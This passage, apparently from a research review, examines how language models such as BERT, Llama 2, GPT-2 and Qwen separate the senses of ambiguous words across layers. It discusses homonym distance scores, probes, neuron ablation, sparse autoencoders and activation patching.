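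RoBERTa-large was almost as accurate as BERT-large in Proietti and colleagues' test on Oxford homonyms, although its D-score is almost 8 points lower. RoBERTa's low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it confuses meanings, since a smaller angle between two meanings can evidently be enough to tell them apart.

Size made little difference among the newer models. Llama 3 scored 16.86 with 3 billion parameters and 16.87 with 8 billion, and the three Qwen models did not differ reliably. In English, the larger BERT, DeBERTa and RoBERTa models beat their smaller versions by 1 to 2 points.

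Scores were much lower in Chinese than in English. This is partly because of training data, since RoBERTa and GPT-2 learned mostly from English text and barely separated the Chinese meanings. But Qwen2.5 learned from a large amount of Chinese text, and its best score was still 6.99, less than half its English one. Ma and colleagues suggest that Chinese words are harder for a model to disambiguate because their characters are themselves ambiguous. They also point out that a simplification of the script merged some characters, so the words for "stage manners" and "typhoon" are now written the same way.

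The two languages also had different word lists and sentences generated by different programs, so the test material may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within one language are safer, and in both languages a multilingual BERT scored lower than the single-language BERT (14.65 against 18.50 in English, 4.96 against 9.63 in Chinese). This agrees with Garí Soler and Apidianaki's result for a multilingual BERT.

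### Part of speech

In almost every comparison, homonyms whose meanings differ in part of speech had higher D-scores than those whose meanings share one, probably because neighbouring words indicate the part of speech. In "She likes to lean" and "The lean wolves", the word before "lean" distinguishes the verb from the adjective, and an autoregressive model can use it too.

Part of speech had a much larger effect in English than in Chinese. Ma and colleagues connect this with English word endings that mark plurals and past tenses, from which a model learns which words are nouns and which are verbs. In English, the effect peaked at an earlier layer than the overall score did in every model except the smaller BERT. Grammatical differences therefore seem to separate a word's vectors in earlier layers, and further differences in meaning in later ones. This supports the suspicion that grammar contributed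 to the well-separated groups for "die" on Coenen and colleagues' map.

Ma and colleagues contrast their result with a 2014 brain-imaging study in which homonyms with different parts of speech caused more neural activity than other homonyms. They interpret this as a difference between people and models. However, an angle measures how different two representations are, while neural activity indicates how hard the brain is working, so a large value for one doesn't require a small value for the other. They also collected no human data on their own sentences.

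### Llama 2 and the two jobs of a layer

The Llama models reached their best English scores at about a fifth of their depth, much earlier than BERT. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, had found a similar pattern in a 32-layer version of Llama 2 with a different test, the Word-in-Context benchmark, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They answered "same" if the cosine similarity of the word's two vectors was above a threshold, which they set separately for each layer on 638 practice pairs and then tested on 1,400 new pairs. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people reach about 80%.

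BERT-large was 71.0% accurate at layer 22 of 24. Llama 2 was 63.6% accurate at layer 11, and its accuracy fell in the upper layers but stayed above chance. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' training. BERT is trained to restore a hidden word, so its upper layers still represent the word at that position. Llama is trained to predict the next word, so its lower layers process the current word and its upper layers prepare the prediction.

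Two further measurements support this account. When the team showed Llama each sentence twice and took the vector of the word *before* the ambiguous one in the second copy, accuracy rose with depth. At that position the model is about to predict the ambiguous word, so its upper layers hold information about the upcoming word. The team also prompted the model to give the ambiguous word's meaning in one word, ending the prompt with a colon. The vector of that colon, from which the model would begin its answer, gave 72.7% accuracy at layer 21, slightly better than BERT-large.

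### What happens at middle depth

Scott and colleagues measured the distance between a word's two meanings across the layers of GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In all three models, the distance rose until the middle layers and then shrank. The median cosine distance in Qwen was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers, and in Llama it was 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48. Meanwhile, the difference between the models' next-word predictions for the two meanings kept growing until the end. A researcher who measured only the late layers would therefore see the distance shrink where the meanings affect the model's output most.

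These are raw distances, not corrected against a baseline. Scott and colleagues argue that correcting them would not remove the peak, because earlier research found that all vectors in autoregressive models are packed most tightly in the middle layers, which should make distances there smaller.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of the middle layers. It examines how far shared wording, rather than shared meaning, makes a model's representations of texts similar. One test compares a sentence about people near "open pizza boxes" with a paraphrase in different words and with a near copy that has "closed" in place of "open". A model passes if the original and the paraphrase lie closer to each other than either does to the near copy. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models often failed at every depth, though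 less often in the upper layers. Models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning also did badly when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

The team then trained linear probes at each layer to identify the input word from its vector. Their accuracy was very high in the lowest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, and declined again near the end. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the accuracy of a linear probe for SemCor's senses also dipped in the middle layers and only partly recovered. The middle layers of that model therefore lost some easily readable information about the word's form without gaining any about its sense.

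This agrees with Ma and colleagues' curves for Llama 3, which peak early, fall in the middle layers and have a smaller second peak later. It fits less well with the middle-layer peak that Scott and colleagues report. But probe results and distance measurements can differ, as in the example of the two round clouds, and Scott and colleagues note that they did not test whether a probe could read the senses at each layer.

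### Inside a single layer of BERT

Each layer has several steps. In *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) took vectors from three points in each of BERT's 12 layers: after self-attention, after the feed-forward step (which processes each word's vector separately), and at the layer's output.

The average cosine similarity between two uses of a word in different senses was 0.63 after self-attention, 0.73 after the feed-forward step and 0.86 at the output. The output vector had a similarity of 0.52 to the word's original stored vector, compared with almost 0 for the self-attention vector. Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest this is because each layer adds its result to its input vector, so much of the input remains in the output. This helps explain why the vectors for two unrelated uses of "bark"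 are still more similar than those for two random words.

They also trained linear classifiers to identify senses. On Haber and Poesio's short sentences, where the ambiguous word always follows an opening "The", the classifiers did best in the middle and upper layers. On longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, accuracy hardly differed between layers. The researchers suspect that some senses were so common in this material that they hid any differences. This is plausible because a classifier that always chooses the most common sense scores the same at every layer.

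In a third set, with only one sentence for each sense, the classifiers failed. This is weak evidence about BERT, because the senses in the test sentences never appeared in training and no classifier could have learned them. It is safer to conclude, as the authors warn, that results from short sentences with the word in a fixed place may not carry over to ordinary text.

### Why studies disagree about the best layer

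Even for a single model, the best layer depends on how one looks for it.

| Model | Measure | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 24 layers | D-score on homonyms (Ma and colleagues) | 15 |
| BERT-large, 24 layers | Accuracy on Word-in-Context (Liu and colleagues) | 22 |
| Spanish BERT, 12 layers | Telling same from different sense (Rivière and colleagues) | 6 |
| Spanish BERT, 12 layers | Predicting human ratings (Rivière and colleagues) | 12 |
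| Llama 2, 32 layers | Word-in-Context, raw vectors (Liu and colleagues) | 6 |
| Llama 2, 32 layers | Word-in-Context, standardised vectors (Liu and colleagues) | 11 |

One cause is that a D-score measures distance, while an accuracy test measures a success rate. Suppose that at one layer, pairs with the same meaning are 50° apart on average and pairs with different meanings 70°, with a standard deviation of 15° in each group. At a later layer, the averages are 20° and 30°, and the standard deviation is 3°. The gap is twice as large at the first layer, so the D-score would be higher there. But if the angles follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages sorts about 75% of the pairs correctly at the first layer and about 95% at the later one. BERT-large could therefore reach its highest D-score at layer 15 and still be most accurate at layer 22.

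Results also depend on the task. Homonyms are easier to separate than the finer senses in Word-in-Context, which may need more layers of processing. The two results for Spanish BERT come from the same sentences and cosine distances, but one is about a yes-or-no distinction and the other is about degrees of relatedness.

Some of the differences in the table are also too small to matter. Rivière and colleagues found that distances at layer 12 of the Spanish model explained 36% of the variation in human ratings and those at layer 7 explained 35%, so the model has no meaningful best layer. Technical choices can affect the results too. In Llama 2, standardising the vectors moved the peak from layer 6 to layer 11 and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

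The training objective accounts for differences between models. DeBERTa-v3 was trained to detect replaced words, and its middle layers did best on the D-score, as they had in Teglia and colleagues' tests with two dictionaries. BERT's last layers remain useful on most tests. Because the layers that work well vary by model, a low score at the last layer alone is poor evidence that a model fails to separate senses. For this reason, the software by Marques and colleagues reports its separation measure at every layer.

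### Why larger autoregressive models can do worse

Like Ma and colleagues' study, *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models* (2024) reports that autoregressive models did worse on word meaning than a bidirectional model with vastly fewer parameters. ("Decoder-only" means autoregressive models of this type, and "encoder-only" means models like BERT.) The autoregressive models' size and the amount of text they learned from evidently do not make up for whatever they lack.

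Llama 2 may do worse than BERT-large because it hasn't yet read the text after the word when it computes the word's vector. Many of Ma and colleagues' sentences put the clue there, as in "The lean boxer danced around the ring". Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving Llama 2 each sentence twice and using the word's vector from the second copy, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 68.1%, which closes 4.5 of the 7.4 points between Llama 2 and BERT-large. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to improve vectors for whole texts.

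Missing context therefore seems to explain more than half, but not all, of the gap on this benchmark. It also does not explain why Llama did worse on verbs than on nouns. Repetition only narrowed that difference from 8.1 to 7.1 points, although Liu and colleagues had attributed it to verbs that come early in the sentence.

Another way to test the explanation is to let the model read in both directions. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied two Llama models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, that other researchers had changed in this way and trained further to fill in hidden words. On Word-in-Context, the change made the smaller model worse and the larger one better. In a simpler test on five-word sentences, the altered models represented words to the right better and words to the left worse. They also became more anisotropic.

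Further training that pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart gave the best results. After it, the smaller Llama beat both sizes of BERT on Word-in-Context using cosine similarity alone. The missing context therefore does hurt performance, but letting an already trained model see it does not fully solve the problem, probably because the model's weights were learned without it. Feng and colleagues used only the last layer, where Llama's word vectors are not at their best, so their unaltered models may look weaker than they are.

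The training objective offers a second explanation, which Liu and colleagues' results support. Llama 2 had the information needed to match BERT at the colon in their prompt, where it was about to answer, rather than in the ambiguous word's own vector. A poor score for the vector at one position therefore doesn't measure what the whole model can do. This also helps account for how well language models explained words in context in Meconi et al., although their vectors separate senses only moderately.

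The effects of architecture and training data are hard to separate in these comparisons. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) found that bidirectional models did better than autoregressive ones on tests of sentence meaning before any pretraining, but worse after large-scale pretraining. On a task that depends on locating particular words in a text, however, the pretrained autoregressive model did better only in English. Reading in both directions may therefore keep more of its advantage for single words than for sentences. Across nine models of up to 70 billion parameters, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that the influence of word form on neuron activity fell more steeply with depth in bidirectional models.

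The four families that Ma and colleagues compared differ in training text, vocabulary and size as well as in reading direction, so their results cannot isolate any one cause. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of bidirectional and autoregressive models with the same architecture, data and training recipe. Running the homonym sentences through those pairs would remove the differences in data, but reading direction and training objective would still vary together, because a model that already sees the next word cannot usefully learn to predict it.

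## Experiments that change the input or the model's activity

Maps, distances and probes describe a model's vectors without changing its input or activity, which leaves two doubts about any separation they show. First, a word's vectors may lie apart only because the sentences have different topics, or close together only because they share a word form, whatever the word means. Second, a probe can succeed even if the model does not use the separation.

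Interventions can address both. Researchers can write sentences that vary topic, word form and meaning separately, or join sentences together and see where a word's vector moves. They can also change numbers inside the model, as Karidi and colleagues did when they replaced a word's input vector with a pseudoword, and check whether the predictions change.

### Homonyms against synonyms

*Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) uses sets of sentences built around 57 homonyms in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician to separate context, word form and meaning. For the vehicle sense of "coach", three sentences differ only in their last word: "We're going to the airport by coach", "by bus" and "by bicycle". Two more use "coach" and "bus" in other contexts, such as a coach delayed by roadworks. The other sense has a matching set, in which a man becomes the new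 "coach", "trainer" or "president". Other native speakers relabelled a sample of the sentence pairs and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels (a kappa of 0.94).

Each test item consists of three words, each in a sentence, two with the same meaning and one with a different meaning. A model passes an item if the vectors for the two words with the same meaning have a higher cosine similarity to each other than either has to the third. Random guessing would pass a third of the items. The table gives the percentage of English items passed by the smaller BERT, using the sum of its last four layers, and by fastText, which stores one fixed vector per word form.

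| What the items test | Example | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in three different sentences | "coach" (bus), "coach" (bus), "coach" (trainer) | 98 | 31 |
| A word, its synonym and a synonym of its other sense | "coach" (bus), "bus", "trainer" | 81 | 55 |
| A synonym against a homonym | "coach" (bus), "bus", "coach" (trainer) | 76 | 3 |
| A different word in the same sentence as a synonym | "coach" (trainer), "trainer", "president" | 44 | 57 |

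BERT passed 51 of the 52 items that use one word in three different sentences. Topic accounts for a good part of this. The average of BERT's vectors for all the words in a sentence, which says little about "coach" in particular, passed 79% of the same items. The word's own vector therefore holds something about the sense beyond the general subject of the sentence. (Fixed vectors should score zero here, because the three are identical and a tie counts as a failure. The 31% presumably comes from inflected forms or rounding.)

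The items that set a synonym against a homonym test how strongly the word form affects the vectors. To pass, a model has to place "coach" the vehicle closer to "bus" than to "coach" the trainer. English BERT usually did, but the Spanish, Portuguese and Galician versions passed only 41%, 38% and 29% of these items, about what guessing would achieve. Those models often placed two unrelated meanings of one word closer together than two synonyms. Accuracy on these items also began to rise at a later layer than on other items, because vectors in the lower layers still mostly reflect the word form.

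BERT did worse than fixed vectors when the sentence stayed the same and the word changed. In one item, "match" in "He was watching a football match" was closer to "stadium" in "He was watching a football stadium" than to "game" in a sentence about the length of a game. Garcia concludes that these models rely so heavily on context that they misrepresent words with different senses in similar sentences.

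That conclusion is about different words rather than the senses of one word. BERT's training may also encourage such errors. BERT learns to predict hidden words, so it is useful for words that fit the same gap to have similar vectors, and "president" fits "appointed as the new ___" as well as "trainer" does. The larger English BERT passed 57% of these items, the same as fastText, so the failure depends partly on model size. The English results also rest on only 14 homonyms, whose sentences recur across many items.

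### Joining two sentences

Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences from SemCor that use the same word in different senses, and joined the sentences in each pair. In one pair, a man "went to London" and another man "went prone on his stomach". If context determines where a word's vector lies, joining the sentences should move the first "went" towards the sense of the second.

The experiment has three steps:

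1. For each word in a pair, compute the centroid of its own sense (the matching centroid) and the centroid of the sense in the other sentence (the opposing centroid).
2. Run each sentence through the smaller BERT alone and compute a similarity ratio, cos(v, matching centroid) / cos(v, opposing centroid), where v is the word's vector. A ratio below 1 means that the vector lies closer to the wrong sense.
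3. Join the two sentences with "and", run the result through BERT, and compute the ratio again.

Joining the sentences lowered the average ratio at every layer. In the last layer it fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the share of words closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. With the projection that Coenen and colleagues had trained to bring out senses, this share was slightly lower in both cases but still rose, from 2.27% to 7.31%.

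They infer that tokens take in meaning from all the surrounding text, even from unrelated sentences. But in one of their controls, joining a random sentence did not change the ratio, so the shift depends on the added sentence using the same word in another sense. The two occurrences of "went" may exchange information because they are the same word, or the context around the second may push the first towards that sense. The ratio does not distinguish between these explanations. It also measures only movement relative to the two centroids, so a random sentence could still move the vector in some other direction.

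The 2.43% underestimates the error rate on new sentences, because each centroid averages all the occurrences of a sense, apparently including the one being tested, which pulls the centroid toward that word's vector. Losing this advantage does not explain the rise, because adding a random sentence would have removed it too. Context therefore moves a word's vector in the predicted direction but seldom across the boundary, since about 92% of the vectors stayed closer to the right centroid even with a competing sense in the same text.

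### Removing the attention that finds the clue

Information about the surrounding words reaches a word's vector through attention, so another approach is to find and remove the responsible part of the attention mechanism. Each layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens take in information from which. Rivière (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help with ambiguous words in Pythia, a family of autoregressive models whose developers published checkpoints from many points in training.

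In versions with 14 million and 410 million parameters, Rivière identified heads whose attention to the disambiguating word rose and fell with the model's disambiguation performance during training. Switching those heads off made disambiguation worse, particularly in the smaller model, so disambiguation causally depends on attention to that word. Some of these heads in the smaller model were highly sensitive to the word's position and part of speech, and may fail when either is unfamiliar. The larger model may have heads that handle such changes better, and its smaller drop in performance would be consistent with spreading disambiguation over more components.

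### Word form and meaning in a model's neurons

After attention, each layer has a feed-forward step that expands a token's vector into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. The smaller BERT and the smallest GPT-2 have 3,072 neurons per layer. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, which is different from polysemy in words. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it uses the same neurons for several concepts.

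In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa suggest a simpler explanation for some of these cases, that a neuron responding to both kinds of "bank" may be responding to the word itself. To measure how much of the overlap comes from word form and how much from meaning, they varied the two independently. The example here uses "board", which WordNet lists with both "plank" and "committee".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
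|---|---|---|
| Same word | "board" (plank) and "board" (plank) | "board" (plank) and "board" (committee) |
| Different word | "board" (plank) and "plank" | "board" (plank) and an unrelated word |

Ait Hou and Hwa took sentences from SemCor for 407 nouns and verbs, with two senses per word and 5 to 15 sentences per sense. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including BERT, ELECTRA, two sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of Llama 2. For every pair of sentences, they compared the activations of all neurons in a layer at the target word's position, mainly by cosine similarity.

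In all nine models, average overlap in neuron activity was highest for the same word with the same meaning, then for the same word with different meanings, then for different words with the same meaning, and lowest for unrelated words. Sharing a form made neuron activity more alike than sharing a meaning did. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with one meaning.

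A ratio expresses the size of this effect. If the four average similarities, in the order just given, are a, b, c and d, it is

R = (b − c) / (a − d)

For example, similarities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would give R = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A value above 0 means form contributes more than meaning. R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last in GPT-2, and from 0.91 to about 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It stayed above 0 at every layer of every model.

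The pattern held for 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, so it does not depend on SemCor's 1960s prose. The ratio in GPT-2 was higher in the Wikipedia sentences, falling from 0.98 to 0.57. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in SemCor, but a version of the measure that needs no synonyms gave similar curves.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect comes partly from the models themselves, not only from their input, because in the autoregressive models the ratio is higher in the first layer than in the stored word vectors. But in GPT-2 the ratio rises only from 0.713 to 0.735, and in BERT and ELECTRA it is lower in the first layer. The decline over the following layers is much larger. The results fit a simpler account, in which two uses of a word start from the same stored vector and context gradually moves them apart without fully removing what they share.

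Clues that come after the word probably add to the effect in the seven autoregressive models. In BERT, which sees the whole sentence, the ratio still fell only to 0.21, so missing context cannot fully explain the effect.

The results suggest that a word's senses lie in different parts of a region specific to that word. Uses with the same meaning were more alike than uses with different meanings, but even uses with different meanings were closer to each other than to their synonyms. The study cannot show whether homonyms and polysemes differ in this respect, because it selected senses that are far apart in WordNet's tree of concepts, and related senses can be far apart there too. For example, the animal sense of "chicken" is under living things and the meat sense is under food.

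### Neurons that distinguish senses

Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons that carry information about sense by scoring each neuron, for each word, on how differently it responds to the word's two senses. The score is |mA − mB| / s, where mA and mB are the neuron's average activations for the two senses and s is its standard deviation within a sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if its score was above 2, and sense-blind if its score was below 0.5 and its activation was above the median.

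Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective at any layer of BERT, ELECTRA and the two GPT-2 models. In the smallest GPT-2, the share was 0.72% to 0.88%, or 22 to 27 neurons per layer. The highest share was 1.80%, in the first layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

Linear probes then distinguished a word's two senses from each group's activations with 91.1% accuracy for sense-selective neurons, 41.9% for sense-blind neurons and 68.9% for randomly chosen neurons. With all three groups, probes identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret this as a clear division in which sense-blind neurons encode the word's form and sense-selective neurons encode both form and meaning.

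The division is probably less clean than the probe scores suggest. If activations are normally distributed, a neuron unrelated to the sense would still score above 2 by chance about 1.3% of the time with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% of the time with ten. So for words with few sentences, some of the neurons counted as selective probably passed the threshold by chance.

The probes also seem to have been tested on the same sentences used to sort the neurons. The 41.9% score suggests this, because guessing would give 50%. Sense-blind neurons are defined as having nearly equal averages for the two senses. If the probe leaves out one sentence of sense A for testing, the average of the remaining A sentences shifts slightly away from that sentence, so the probe tends to assign it to sense B. Reusing the sentences also inflates the selective group's score.

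The results of a second test were less extreme. On the 20 nouns of Loureiro and colleagues' dataset, classifiers using GPT-2's activations were 89.8% accurate with the most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with sense-blind neurons. Many sense-blind neurons together evidently carry a good deal of information about sense, even though each one's activation hardly differs between the two meanings, as was the case with the individual dimensions of the two round clouds.

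Ait Hou and Hwa also selected neurons without using sense labels, choosing those that respond steadily to all uses of one word and differently to other words. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind and 0.1% sense-selective. This result does not depend on the sorting problem, and it supports their main point that much of the activity at an ambiguous word concerns the word's form.

### Switching neurons off

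Ait Hou and Hwa then tested whether the model relies on the sense-selective neurons by using mean-ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the dataset so that it no longer depends on the particular sentence. They did this in all layers at the position of the ambiguous word, with equal numbers of neurons in each group.

They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows the change in GPT-2's perplexity, averaged over 53 words, after 142 neurons per group were removed.

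| Neurons removed | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for one sense made predictions worse mainly in sentences with that sense, as expected if the model uses them. But the effects are small and noisy. Removing random neurons *lowered* perplexity on sense A by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 from removing the neurons selective for that sense. Only the result for sense B is clearly distinguishable from noise.

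Another test measured whether GPT-2 favours words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" for one meaning of "bank" and "shore" for the other. On held-out sentences it did so 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. This is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the sense-selective neurons, because the test sentences were new. Accuracy was still about 65% without them, which suggests that they contribute to telling senses apart but that most of the ability remains when they are removed, although Ait Hou and Hwa call them causally necessary.

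The difference between removing selective neurons and removing other groups of neurons also shrinks as models get larger. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the overall predictions 3 to 5 times as much as removing other groups, compared with only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion. The absolute changes were tiny in all the models. Larger models may spread information about senses more widely, or may be less sensitive to losing about 50 neurons in a layer.

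A final experiment tried to remove the influence of word form. For 62 words with synonyms, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the synonym's average activation from the word's, which should leave mostly the contribution of the form. They then used PCA to find the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 of these directions, less than 1% of the dimensions, lowered the ratio R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. With 50 removed, meaning produced more overlap than form.

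The influence of word form would then be compact enough to subtract before measuring distances between senses. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The gap between the two similarities (one word with two meanings, and two words with one meaning) reportedly shrinks, but the listed changes in those similarities would widen it, so some of the signs must be wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

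Since single neurons respond to so many things, interpretability researchers often break a model's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on a language model's vectors. It approximates each vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features:

x ≈ b + f1 d1 + f2 d2 + … + fM dM

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each weight f, which is zero or positive, measures how active that feature is. There are many more features than numbers in x, but only a few are active at a time. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(f1 + … + fM), where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalises error, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. For GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, a typical autoencoder might have 24,576 features, of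 which about 530 are active for any one token.

Ideally, each feature of a sparse autoencoder stands for one concept, so the two senses of an ambiguous word such as "space" should activate different features. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, using 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context benchmark. The ambiguous word has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half. For each sentence they found the feature most active at the ambiguous word. The autoencoder is right about a pair if this feature is the same when the senses match and different when they don't.

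Their own autoencoders for GPT-2 were right 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose with more features, then levelled off at about 64 features per number in the vector. They also tested autoencoders published by other groups. The table shows how often the strongest feature was the same in both sentences, and the resulting accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Same sense | Different senses | Accuracy |
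|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94 | 62 | 66 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 72 | 68 | 51 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 74 | 70 | 52 |

In GPT-2, the strongest feature was more likely to change when the word's sense changed, but it stayed the same for most pairs with different senses. In the other two models, it changed about equally often whether or not the sense did. Those models may still distinguish senses, because the test uses only the strongest of several hundred active features. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that this feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning, and the sense may well show up in weaker features.

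To see what the strongest features represent, they used the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the model into scores for the next token, as if it came from the last layer. The features do look like senses. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, the top tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When "space" meant the gap between someone's teeth, they included "occupied" and "vacated".

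The result for "ball" in the sense of a dance is less convincing. The top five tokens were, in order, "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with social gatherings, but adding "oons", "istics" or "park" to "ball" gives "balloons", "ballistics" or "ballpark". The feature seems to respond to the letters of the word rather than to dancing.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that such features are common. They examined GPT-2 autoencoders with about 32,000 and 128,000 features and one autoencoder for a Pythia model. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. Quadrupling the number of features hardly changed this share (31.7% against 32.6% in GPT-2's first layer and 17.7% against 22.4% in a later one).

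They describe these features as blending senses or encoding word form, but their main example fits neither description well. One feature responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active for 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active that often cannot identify a particular word and more likely reflects something general, such as grammar or position. The 18% to 36% is therefore best understood as the share of active features that do not help distinguish two senses, some of which may be unrelated to either sense.

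Minegishi and colleagues also asked where in GPT-2 the senses separate. The strongest feature differed between senses more often from about the sixth layer onwards, and more often in the output of attention than in that of the feed-forward step. They conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish senses. This is plausible, because attention brings in the context, but the measure is weak evidence for it. As they note, features that switched on at random would differ for almost every pair and so score almost perfectly. In the output of attention, the strongest feature also matched less often when the sense was the *same*, so less consistent features may explain part of its high score.

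### Similar vectors, different predictions

In the three models that Scott and colleagues tested, the vectors for a word's two meanings moved partly back together in the late layers while the predictions kept diverging. The researchers measured the difference between two sets of predictions, P and Q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), summed over all possible next tokens. It is 0 if the predictions are identical. They used the logit lens to get predictions from the layers before the last.

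They then tested whether the vectors determine the predictions by swapping them, a method called activation patching. For example, "bank" is at the same position in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The researchers ran one sentence through the model, copied the vector for "bank" at a given layer, and replaced the vector for "bank" in the other sentence with it. They then ran the remaining layers and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. The table shows the results for homonyms in GPT-2.

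| Layers | Cosine distance | Divergence of predictions | Match after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.069 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Middle | 0.215 | 10.7 | 79% |
| Late | 0.167 | 16.5 | 97% |

The match rose from 28% to 95% in Llama and from 23% to 95% in Qwen, the two larger models. Results were almost the same for words with related but diverged meanings, such as "mouse", which reached matches of 93% to 97% in the late layers of all three models.

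Similar vectors can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose that the vector for "bank" is (10, 1) in a river sentence and (10, −1) in a money sentence. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the large first number dominates. But the model computes a score for each possible next token from the numbers in one vector, not from the angle between two, and the odds between two tokens grow exponentially with the difference in their scores. If the score for "water" is 5 times the second number and the score for "loan" is −5 times the second number, "water" is about 22,000 times as likely as "loan" after the first vector, and the reverse is true after the second. A researcher who measured only cosine similarity would find that the two senses share a region.

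The 95% match after the swap is weaker evidence than it seems. If the researchers took the model's predictions at the ambiguous word, as seems likely from so close a match, then late vectors must determine them, because after the last layer the prediction depends only on the vector at that word. The middle-layer results are more informative, because a swapped vector still carried over most of the other sentence's predictions with many steps of processing left. By that depth, the vector for "bank" already holds most of what distinguishes the two contexts.

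The effect of swapping the vector need not come from the word's sense. The predictions after "steep bank" and "local bank" differ partly because the adjectives differ, and the swap transfers all the information in the vector. Isolating the effect of sense would require pairs of sentences that differ as much in wording but use the word in the same sense. Scott and colleagues used reordered sentences, such as those about the cat and the mouse, only as a control for distances and did not swap vectors between them.

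Some of the sentence pairs used to measure the distances also cannot show any separation. In "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the clue to the sense comes only after "pen", so the two vectors for "pen" are identical. Such pairs lower the average distance without showing how the model represents the two senses.

Even so, the gap between distance and prediction may explain an earlier puzzling result. According to Scott and colleagues, Capone and colleagues found in 2024 that when language models rated how similar two uses of a word are, their ratings agreed moderately with human judgements but only weakly with the distances between the models' own vectors. Models could give sensible answers about senses even when their late-layer vectors for those senses are barely separated.

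In a final experiment, Scott and colleagues set the vectors at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two meanings survived in later layers. In the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen, this removed nearly all the separation in both the vectors and the predictions. In Llama, the distances between vectors shrank by only 4% to 14%, while the differences in predictions shrank by 95% to 100%, so a model can keep the vectors for two meanings apart even when its predictions no longer reflect the difference. But zeroing a layer is much cruder than replacing the activations of some 50 neurons per layer with their averages. It produces activity unlike any that occurred in training, and predictions could collapse for reasons unrelated to word senses.
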